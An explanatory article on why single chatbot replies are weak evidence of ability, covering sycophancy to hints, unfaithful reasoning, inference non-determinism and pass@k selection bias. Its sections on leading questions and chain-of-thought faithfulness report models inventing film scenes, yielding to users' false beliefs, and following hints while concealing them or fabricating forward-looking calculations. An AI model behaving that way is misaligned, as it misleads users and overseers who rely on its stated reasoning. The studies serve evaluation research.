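Both models are old now. Newer ones need less help with competition mathematics but still benefit from clues on harder material. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains puzzles that people wrote and posted online, sometimes with hints. Deleting the hints from 40 puzzles lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15. Scores changed little on puzzles with a single hint, and most of the loss came from those with two or more. On 215 puzzles that never had hints, the scores of the two runs differed by at most 1.4 points,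 so chance does not easily explain the drop.

A hint seems to be more persuasive when it comes with plausible reasoning. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, added wrong suggestions to probability problems with counterintuitive answers. Relative to the score without hints, accuracy fell by 11% when the suggestion was a bare wrong number, by 7% when it was a fallacious argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when it was a wrong solution produced by another language model. There were only 20 problems, so the difference between 11% and 7% may mean nothing, but the 34% drop stands out. People do much the same thing when they paste one chatbot's answer into another to get a second opinion.

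Some experiments find much smaller effects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, took 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese web searches and added "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No". Mistaken beliefs reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao by at most 5.2 points, and hardly changed Doubao's when its reasoning was switched on. With reasoning off, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain", but its overall accuracy fell much less, so other answers must have improved. Still, a mild statement of belief on an ordinary factual question may do little harm.

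### The film scenes that did not exist

A leading question can also supply a false fact for the model to build on. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on the 1,000 top-rated films on IMDb. They first discussed each film's characters and scenes with the model, then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" as if it existed. They estimated that only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler, but the models confirmed such a scene in 40.9% of films on average. When a model did not, the researchers insisted that they meant an explicit reference, which raised the average to 53.3%. For *Good Will Hunting*, which has no such scene, GPT invented a plausible one.

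RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that the second nudge increased agreement by 28 percent. This is a relative increase, and the average rose by about 12 percentage points. Agreement after both nudges ranged from 7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sonnet 4's figure is below the true share of films that mention Hitler, so the model must have failed to confirm some scenes that do exist, and its low rate of agreement does not mean it was accurate. Another language model graded the responses and made some mistakes.

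Dutta and colleagues call the Hitler results anecdotal, and they then built a more careful test. Each model wrote true and false statements about a film and later judged such statements in a neutral check, without any pressure. The researchers then presented the model's own false statements back to it as things a user seemed to believe. In the neutral check, the models judged 91% to 95% of the statements correctly, excluding those where they said they didn't know. When the user seemed to believe the false statements, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted them nearly half the time, according to RIT, while Claude was the most resistant. The errors therefore did not come only from gaps in the models' knowledge of the films. All the models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and RIT cautions that the versions in chat apps may behave differently from those tested.

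### When it is reasonable to follow the hint

Nobody could reasonably confirm a scene that they know does not exist. But a doctor's diagnosis is evidence, and a model that is unsure would be foolish to ignore it. In the earlier calculation at temperature 1, the model gave glandular fever 64% and Lyme disease 20%. Treat those figures as its honest uncertainty, and suppose that doctors get such cases right 80% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three illnesses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Lyme disease after the doctor has named it is

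$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times \tfrac{0.20}{3}} = 0.75$$

A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore switch to Lyme disease. It would be wrong to call that sycophancy.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions, 50 or 100 times each, to see how consistently each model answered. Then they let the model choose an answer, suggested a different, wrong one, and recorded whether it switched. On questions about medical diagnosis, the models switched 29% of the time on average when their earlier answers had been unanimous, and 40% when they had varied. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where it switched on 7% of the questions it had answered consistently and 77% of the others. For GPT-5.4 on diagnosis, the rates were nearly the same, at 17% and 18%.

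Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found a similar pattern when the question suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor, OpenAI's o3-mini, reasoning step by step, adopted it on 12% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided and 27% of those it had got wrong. Models seem to rely more on hints when they know less about the question.

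Uncertainty explains only part of the behaviour. The 29% in Guo and colleagues' diagnosis test comes from answers that the model had previously given every time. A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't prove knowledge, but the suggestions were wrong too. Even if a chatbot is sensible to trust a doctor who suggests Lyme disease, its agreement doesn't show that it could have made the diagnosis itself.

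### Why a convincing explanation does not settle it

The chatbot's explanation of how Lyme disease accounts for the fever and the aching joints may be correct, but it doesn't show that the chatbot could have made the diagnosis if the woman hadn't supplied it. A student can also explain a solution well after reading it at the back of the book.

Researchers test this by comparing replies with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations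 never mentioned the letter and gave other reasons for the answer.

By 2025, some chatbots used reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning models still disclosed hints more often than ordinary models did. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three reasoning models mentioned a Stanford professor's suggestion between 47% and 68% of the time, against 13% for the best ordinary model.

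Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards, producing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The written steps alone looked like a calculation done in the usual order.

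Models vary widely in how often they disclose that a hint influenced their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open reasoning models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints about what a user or expert believed. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), distinguishes the model's working from the final answer that the user sees. In 10,506 cases where a model followed a wrong hint, words related to the hint appeared in both places 32.4% of the time, only in the working 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned it in the final answer, which is usually the only part that a screenshot of a chat shows.

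These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a word such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in about 97% of the replies that adopted that opinion, but the language model used to judge disclosure for *Lie to Me* put the rate at 53.9%. A reply can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

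Most of the hints in Young's experiments were designed to mislead, whereas a tester who shows off a chatbot usually supplies the right answer. Chatbots may mention correct hints even less often. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In the competition problems that Marioriyad and colleagues used, the professor's right answer raised GPT-4o's score by 30 points, but only 4% of its replies mentioned the hint. So in at least a quarter of the problems, it must have got the right answer from the hint without saying so. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 68% to 94%, and it never mentioned the professor. When the hint was an unsolved arithmetic expression instead of a plain number, Gemini referred to it in more than three-quarters of its replies, perhaps because it had to work the expression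 out.

A careful reader can catch some of this. Feng and colleagues found calculation errors, invented facts and one-sided arguments in reasoning that defended a suggested answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, had a language model rate about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Given one of each, the model would rate the unfaithful one as more suspicious 78% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but far too low to certify the reasoning in a single screenshot.

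One of their examples resembles the woman's case. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice mathematics problem, and it chose option E, which was wrong. When given a hint towards the right answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second reply could not have known that the model had failed without help. The researchers knew because they had also asked the question without the hint. Even so, one reply of each kind is weak evidence, since another run without the hint might also have produced B.

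## Repeated runs of the same question

A model can get the same problem right on one run and wrong on another. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask the same model the same question many times. They can compare either the wording of the replies or the answers, and the two comparisons give very different results. A change in wording affects accuracy only if it changes the answer, and two replies with hardly a sentence in common may still name the same illness.

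### Random draws and seeds

The most obvious cause of variation is the random draw that selects each token. Software usually makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose numbers look random but follow entirely from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal describe the draw as a lookup in which the decoder lays the candidates' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, takes the next number from the generator, and selects the candidate whose stretch contains that number. In the illness example at temperature 1, glandular fever occupies 0 to 0.64 and Lyme disease 0.64 to 0.84, so a draw of 0.31 gives glandular fever and a draw of 0.70 gives Lyme disease.

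Someone who controls the seed can repeat a "random" reply exactly, as long as the model, the input and the calculated probabilities stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal include a short program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model, and gives both the same seed so that they produce the same text. Some companies offer programmers a similar control for their commercial models. They try to make replies repeatable but don't guarantee it, because the systems that run the models can change.

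### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same question often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw and the reply should always be the same. Researchers call this non-determinism, meaning that the same input gives different output under the same settings. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote in September 2025, explains why it happens.

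Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. In the article's example, which keeps three significant digits, adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1230, because the sum rounds from 1234 back to 1230 after each 4. Adding them in pairs gives 1230 and 8, and their sum, 1238, rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but a model performs a vast number of additions for every token. When He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, he got 102 different totals.

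Thinking Machines Lab found that the common explanation for why the order of addition changes from one run to the next is incomplete. According to that explanation, graphics processors, on which most large models run, do many calculations at once, so whichever part finishes first may be added first. But a graphics processor can multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and produce exactly the same result each time.

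Other users' requests change the order. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the batch's size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers and a chip that has two processing units. If a request is alone on the server, the kernel gives each unit two of the numbers and then adds the two subtotals, so that neither unit is idle. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each unit to take whole requests, and it adds each request's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would give 1240 on a quiet server and 1230 on a busy one.

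SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a documentation page for an open-source program that runs language models on servers, also names varying batch sizes as the main cause. No information leaks from one person's question into another's reply, and if everyone sent the same requests in the same batches, the replies would be identical. But users can't see or control what others are asking, so the output varies for no reason visible to them.

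Such small errors usually make no difference to the text. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a slight shift can then change which one is more likely. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten exam questions through four open models, each time in a batch with other questions, and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The shifts were similar in all four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. If some models still give more consistent replies than others, it is probably because they more often give one token a probability close to 1, or because they write shorter answers, which have fewer points where two replies can diverge.

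These shifts also occur at ordinary temperatures, where they slightly change the odds of each draw. A user would not notice them there, because the draw itself causes far more variation.

### A thousand replies about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

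All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 versions came from replies that said Queens and diverged later. One different token can change everything after it, as it can when tokens are drawn at random.

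The researchers then replaced the ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 replies were now identical. Only the kernels had changed, so this is strong evidence that the ordinary kernels caused the variation. The researchers counted different texts without checking how many contained a mistake, so the result is not evidence about accuracy. Both versions of the birthplace are right, because Queens is part of New York City.

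### What the fix costs and who uses it

A kernel that must always add numbers in the same order can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies from a small model with ordinary kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fixed-order kernels, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one of them.

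Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown with a large model. When the server was writing 32 replies at once, adding one token to each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. In their tests, the batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. Their alternative keeps most of the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant. The server processes each new question on its own, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries while it writes the replies. With this method, adding a token to each reply took 32.6 milliseconds, which is still slower than with ordinary kernels.

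Despite the slowdown, the idea spread quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode added to SGLang in the same month as the Feynman experiment. vLLM, another open-source program of this type, offers a similar mode, described on its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. That mode is still in beta, and whoever runs the server has to switch it on. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using batch-invariant kernels both to train and to run its model, with what it calls minimal loss of speed.

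Engineers want repeatable output mainly for their own work. vLLM lists finding bugs and training models among the uses for repeatable output, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives much the same reasons. A person typing into a chat app has no setting to turn it on.

The modes also do not always do what their names suggest. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that a server varies more than batch size. It may also process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. They ran the same requests under different conditions and checked whether the model's scores for the next token matched to the last digit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test, as did one of the two versions of SGLang's. With Gemma 3 4B, both versions of both modes failed in every type of test. For instance, when only the batch changed, the scores matched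 in 193 of 296 comparisons with one version of vLLM's mode switched on, and in 70 with it switched off.

A mismatch in the last digit may not change any words in the reply, and Qin and colleagues do not call these failures bugs. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they proved mathematically that it should, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software. It is slower than the ordinary modes of the two established programs. For now, a report that someone used a "deterministic mode" does not by itself guarantee identical replies.

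### Causes outside the model

Even if a chatbot's arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, its reply could change if the input or the model changed. A company may update a model or the software around it without the user noticing. A web search may return a page that did not exist the day before, or time out and return nothing. Hydari and Iqbal add changes in databases, files and the time of day, and stress that neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed has any effect on these. Someone who types the same question on Monday and Friday may therefore not be running the same test. If the chatbot has memory, Friday's input may also include details from Monday's chat.

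A service can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If it stores replies and returns them when a question is repeated, ten identical replies may come from a single run. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) chose open models that they could run themselves because commercial services may store replies without users knowing.

Researchers who test commercial models have to accept much of this variation. When a company fixes the temperature, as OpenAI does for GPT-5, researchers can only repeat the question and measure how much the answers vary.

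### How much the score changes between runs

For *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), Atil, Aykent and colleagues tested five models in February 2025 through the companies' online services, giving each model eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times. Even with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed, a model's best and worst runs differed by 5% to 15% in accuracy on some of the sets. When the team ran one of the models, Llama 3 8B, on its own chips without the usual techniques for speeding it up, the results were the same every time, which fits the explanation from batching.

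Wording varied much more than answers. On questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions but used exactly the same words for only 46%.

College mathematics was one of the least stable subjects. There were 100 questions, each with four options, and every prompt included five solved examples. The published figures make it possible to sort the questions by what happened over the ten runs:

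| Model | Median score | Right in all ten runs | Right in some runs | Wrong in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.5% | 22 | 63 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 34 | 5 | 61 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.5% | 3 | 72 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 4 | 46 | 50 |

GPT-4o answered 44% of these questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. A single reply to one of those questions could have supported either praise or criticism of the model.

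The paper's summary also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. Both scores combine the results of all ten runs, so the gap is not a difference between two runs. Atil and colleagues counted a question as right for the best possible score if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst possible score only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, this gives 75% and 3%, but no actual run scored near either figure. A tester could show the 75% by keeping only the best reply to each question.

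All five models are old, and the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots. The program that extracted answers from the replies also used many fixed rules and may have got some wrong. Longer replies were less stable, as the work of Fu and colleagues suggests they would be. This pattern should hold for longer than the percentages, because current models often write at great length before they answer.

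### Longer tasks and agents

The longest outputs come from agents, models that work through a task by taking actions such as opening files and running programs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass automatic tests. The researchers put each model into two control programs and ran each of the six set-ups ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

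The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one run per system, and a gap of that size could easily be luck.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more consistent. One set-up with the model Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at zero, a slightly wider range than at its usual temperature. Zero only delayed the point at which two attempts diverged. With DeepSWE-preview in one of the control programs, a typical pair of attempts diverged at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at zero. This agent also solved fewer problems at zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature. Another model, Devstral 2, did equally well at both. A tester who chooses temperature zero to get consistent results may therefore measure a weaker system than the one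 people use.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, handles lists that span several pages. Two attempts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, the model proposed searching for the relevant component in one attempt and checking the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it then searched a single file and found the right component, but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to that early difference in phrasing. The difference certainly led to a different first search, but the model made many other choices afterward, and one of those could have mattered more.

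### A model that stayed near 96%

Some results vary little between runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 to write 258 small examples, each obeying or breaking one of 43 rules, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". The examples had to be in Alloy, a language for describing software designs precisely, so a program could check them. In three runs GPT-5 produced 247, 251 and 246 valid examples, each close to 96% of the total. For 33 of the 43 rules, the number of valid examples was the same in every run, though the examples themselves may have differed.

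GPT-5's score varied far more with the prompt than between repeated runs. It scored 96% with several worked examples in the prompt, 79% with one and 46% with none. The researchers tested the one-example and no-example prompts only once each, but the three repeated runs differed by only two points.

Three runs of one task cannot show that GPT-5 is steady in general. A score near 100% also leaves little room for variation, because there can't be many questions that the model gets right in some runs and wrong in others. Still, the result helps correct the idea that a chatbot's answers are a matter of chance. On a well-specified task that a model does well, one run can give a fair idea of the overall score.

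### Stable averages and unstable answers

A steady score over many questions can hide a great deal of change in the single answers. Suppose a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and that the questions and runs are independent of one another. Over $N$ questions, the standard deviation of its score, which measures how far a typical run lies from the average, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

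Two hypothetical models take a test of 1,000 questions. One always gets the same 600 right, so it scores 60% every time. The other has a 60% chance of getting each question right on every run. The standard deviation of its score is about 1.5 points, so nearly all its runs will score between 57% and 63%. The two models' scores will be almost the same. But if the second model takes the test twice, 48% of its answers on average will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The total score doesn't show this because the changes in the two directions nearly cancel out.

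Pinhanez and colleagues found real models close to both extremes. They ran a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times at each of several temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten.

| Model and temperature | Average score | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
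| Llama 3 8B, at 1.0 | 43% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 0.3 | 65% | 58% | 22% | 21% |
| DeepSeek 7B, at 0.3 | 49% | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, at 0.7 | 69% | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.3 | 81% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Llama 3 8B, in the first row, was consistent on only 11% of the questions. The standard deviation of its score was just 0.6 points, so it would have looked very reliable from the totals alone. It is an extreme case, because this version had no training in following instructions and the temperature was high. At low temperatures the small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions, and the three larger ones on at least 96%.

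Agents show the same contrast. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the software problems per run, but only 15.5% in all five runs.

Mixtral 8x7B appears in both tables, with very different results. On college mathematics at temperature zero, it gave the same answer in all ten runs to only 7 of the 100 questions. On general knowledge at temperature 0.7, where the decoder draws at random, it was consistent on 98% of questions. The second test had a slightly looser standard for consistency, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Its questions were mostly easier to answer from memory, and Pinhanez and colleagues ran the model on their own machines and let it write only three tokens, enough for the letter of an option. Calling a model consistent therefore makes little sense without saying what the task was and how much the model was allowed to write.

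An informal test doesn't benefit from averaging over many answers. The woman asked about one set of symptoms, and even a chatbot that got the same score every time it took a medical exam could have named a different illness on the next run.

### When every run gives the same wrong answer

An answer that a chatbot gives every time can still be wrong. In the illness example, setting the temperature to zero would make the model name glandular fever every time, eliminating the one reply in five that was right. Qin and colleagues likewise note that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing the wrong output. Their definition also covers only repeats of the exact same prompt, so adding a comma to the question could still change the answer.

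Many of the answers that stayed the same across runs were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most consistent of the five models on college mathematics. It gave the same answer in all ten runs to 89 of the 100 questions, but only 34 of those answers were right and 55 were wrong. GPT-4o was much less consistent but much more accurate.

Consistency can still be useful evidence that an answer is right. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 65% overall at temperature 0.3, but 73% on the questions it answered consistently. At temperature 1, where answers are more likely to vary at random, it answered fewer questions consistently and got 86% of those right. The same check was almost useless for Mixtral, which answered nearly every question consistently, so its consistent answers were right about as often as its answers overall.

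GPT-5's mistakes in Alloy show why more runs may not help. Under one rule, a professor cannot teach colleagues. In the researchers' course system, professors can also enrol as students, and "colleagues" meant people who teach a course together. GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor in all three runs, and nine of its 30 invalid examples came from this misreading. Many of the researchers' students had misunderstood the word in the same way. GPT-5 also misread a rule about what users of a social network can see in every run. The researchers caught these errors because they had a correct version of each rule to check the examples against.

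## The arithmetic of picking the best answer

When a model's answers vary between runs, a tester who asks several times can choose which reply to show. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each run, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A single run fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. In every other case, at least one run succeeds. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in $k$ runs pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed pass^k:

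$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly gets at least one of five replies right 83% of the time ($1-0.7^5$), so someone who posts the best of the five will usually make it look as if it knows the answer. The model gets all five right 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$) and would almost always fail a test that required this.

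In the invented illness case, the model named Lyme disease in 20% of replies when the question contained no hint. A person who kept requesting new replies until Lyme disease appeared would need five on average, and would see it within five 67% of the time. With the doctor's diagnosis in the question, the chance per reply rose to 53%, so Lyme disease would appear within two replies, the number the woman needed, 78% of the time.

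### Estimating the probabilities from recorded runs

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so testers estimate from recorded runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the standard estimators for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

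Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Ten runs, for example, can be paired in 45 ways. If three of the ten succeed, both runs fail in 21 pairs and both succeed in 3, so the estimates are 53% for pass@2 and 7% for pass^2.

Putting 3/10 into the simpler formulas gives 51% for pass@k and 9% for pass^k. These results differ because the simpler formulas in effect allow the same run to be chosen twice, and a successful run paired with itself counts as two successes. On average this makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low. Neither method helps much when there are few runs. Ten failures out of ten give an estimate of zero, but a model with a 10% chance of success would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time.

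A more serious mistake is to apply the formulas to an average over many tasks. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview, for instance, solved 34.4% of its software problems per run. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts mattered only for the ones in between. The correct method is to apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results.

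The formulas also assume that runs are independent, and they may not be. Typing "try again" in the same conversation does not produce an independent run, and a service that stores replies may return the same one five times. Five runs on the same afternoon may also draw on the same misleading web page, and would then succeed or fail together more often than the formulas predict. Using a separate chat for each run prevents only the first of these problems.

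Giving two models many tries can also hide a real difference between them. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training, on about 500 simulated business tasks. The training clearly improved success on a single attempt, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But with five attempts at each task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it almost disappeared.

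### How much a selected success proves

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a chatbot gets a certain kind of question right 90% of the time or only 30%. Someone decides in advance to ask it one question and report the result either way, and the chatbot answers correctly. A correct answer is three times as likely if the chatbot's accuracy is 90% than if it is 30%, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be 75% confident in the higher one.

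If the tester instead tries up to five times and posts the first success, the better model will almost always provide one, but the weaker model will too, 83% of the time. The ratio is now only about 1.2 to 1, and the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 55%. The table shows how different reports about the same kind of test compare:

| What the reader learns | Chance with the 90% model | Chance with the 30% model | What it favours |
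|---|---|---|---|
| One planned run succeeded | 90% | 30% | Better model, 3 to 1 |
| At least one of two runs succeeded | 99% | 51% | Better model, 1.9 to 1 |
| At least one of five runs succeeded | over 99.9% | 83% | Better model, 1.2 to 1 |
| All five runs succeeded | 59% | 0.24% | Better model, 243 to 1 |
| Two runs failed, then the third succeeded | 0.9% | 14.7% | Weaker model, 16 to 1 |

In both the third and last rows, the tester stopped as soon as the model got it right. Stopping then does no harm if the tester reports every try, because readers can multiply the probabilities of the failures and the success. The result may even count against the model. Readers can't do this if they see only a screenshot of the last reply. If they think the tester was equally likely to have planned one run or allowed up to five, a posted success favours the better model by about 1.7 to 1.

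A lucky reply can also come on the first try. GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning*, a post about an older model, describes a still image from a Russian news broadcast about the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines. The model connected the image to "Bolshaya igra", which it said was a Russian theory of a long struggle with the West. A researcher saw this as a glimmer of human-like general intelligence. On the second run, the model treated the phrase as the name of a source with a website. On the third, it explained that *Bolshaya igra*, "The Big Game", was a Russian television talk show and that the image came from it.

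The GDELT Project recommends running a prompt three to five times in fresh sessions and crediting the model with an ability only if most runs succeed. With five runs, this rule works fairly well in the example above, passing the 90% model 99% of the time and the 30% model 16% of the time. For benchmarks, the post recommends a stricter rule that counts a question as failed if any of five runs is wrong, which would fail the 90% model 41% of the time. That may be a sensible standard for a system that has to work every time, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model is right.

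### Many testers who each ask once

The person who got the impressive first reply about the Russian broadcast had not discarded any replies. But people are much more likely to post an impressive reply than a dull one, so the same selection happens across many testers.

If 500 people each give a chatbot the same difficult task once, and it succeeds 2% of the time, about ten of them will get a success, and the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If only those people post, readers will see about ten independent successes and no failures. Every poster can truthfully say that it worked on the first try, but readers won't know how many people tried.

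The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described this bias in attempts on the Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. People and companies have little reason to report that their tool made no progress, and such reports are less likely to spread. Tao pointed to a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded both successes and failures, and which put the true success rate at only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems still open, even that rate would produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions, which would look impressive as a list. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the low rate alongside Neel Somani's use of the model to solve problem 281.

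That was in January 2026, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems, including a famous one about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Reporting of the results has not improved as much. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the systems attempted.

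Collections of failures arise in the same way. If 500 people ask an easy question that a chatbot gets right 98% of the time, about ten will get a wrong answer, and those are the replies worth posting. With that many people asking, we should expect ten screenshots of silly mistakes even from an excellent model, and ten of brilliant answers even from one that nearly always fails. A critic can find mistakes faster by asking the same question again. Even a model that is right 90% of the time makes at least one mistake in five tries 41% of the time.

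One person can select good answers alone by choosing which questions to show. Someone who asks twenty different questions, once each, of a model that answers 30% correctly will have about six good answers to post. Repeating those six questions would not fully correct the impression, because they may be easy for the model. It could answer them correctly every time and still fail most of the others.

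### Rewording until it works

Testers who get a bad reply often change the question before asking again. This can be a reasonable way to find out what the model needs, but it is also another try. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models to choose between two options in questions designed to reveal social bias. Across three wordings with the same meaning, the choice changed at least once in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls. The difference is modest, but rewording the question gives a tester a somewhat better chance of getting the desired answer than repeating it.

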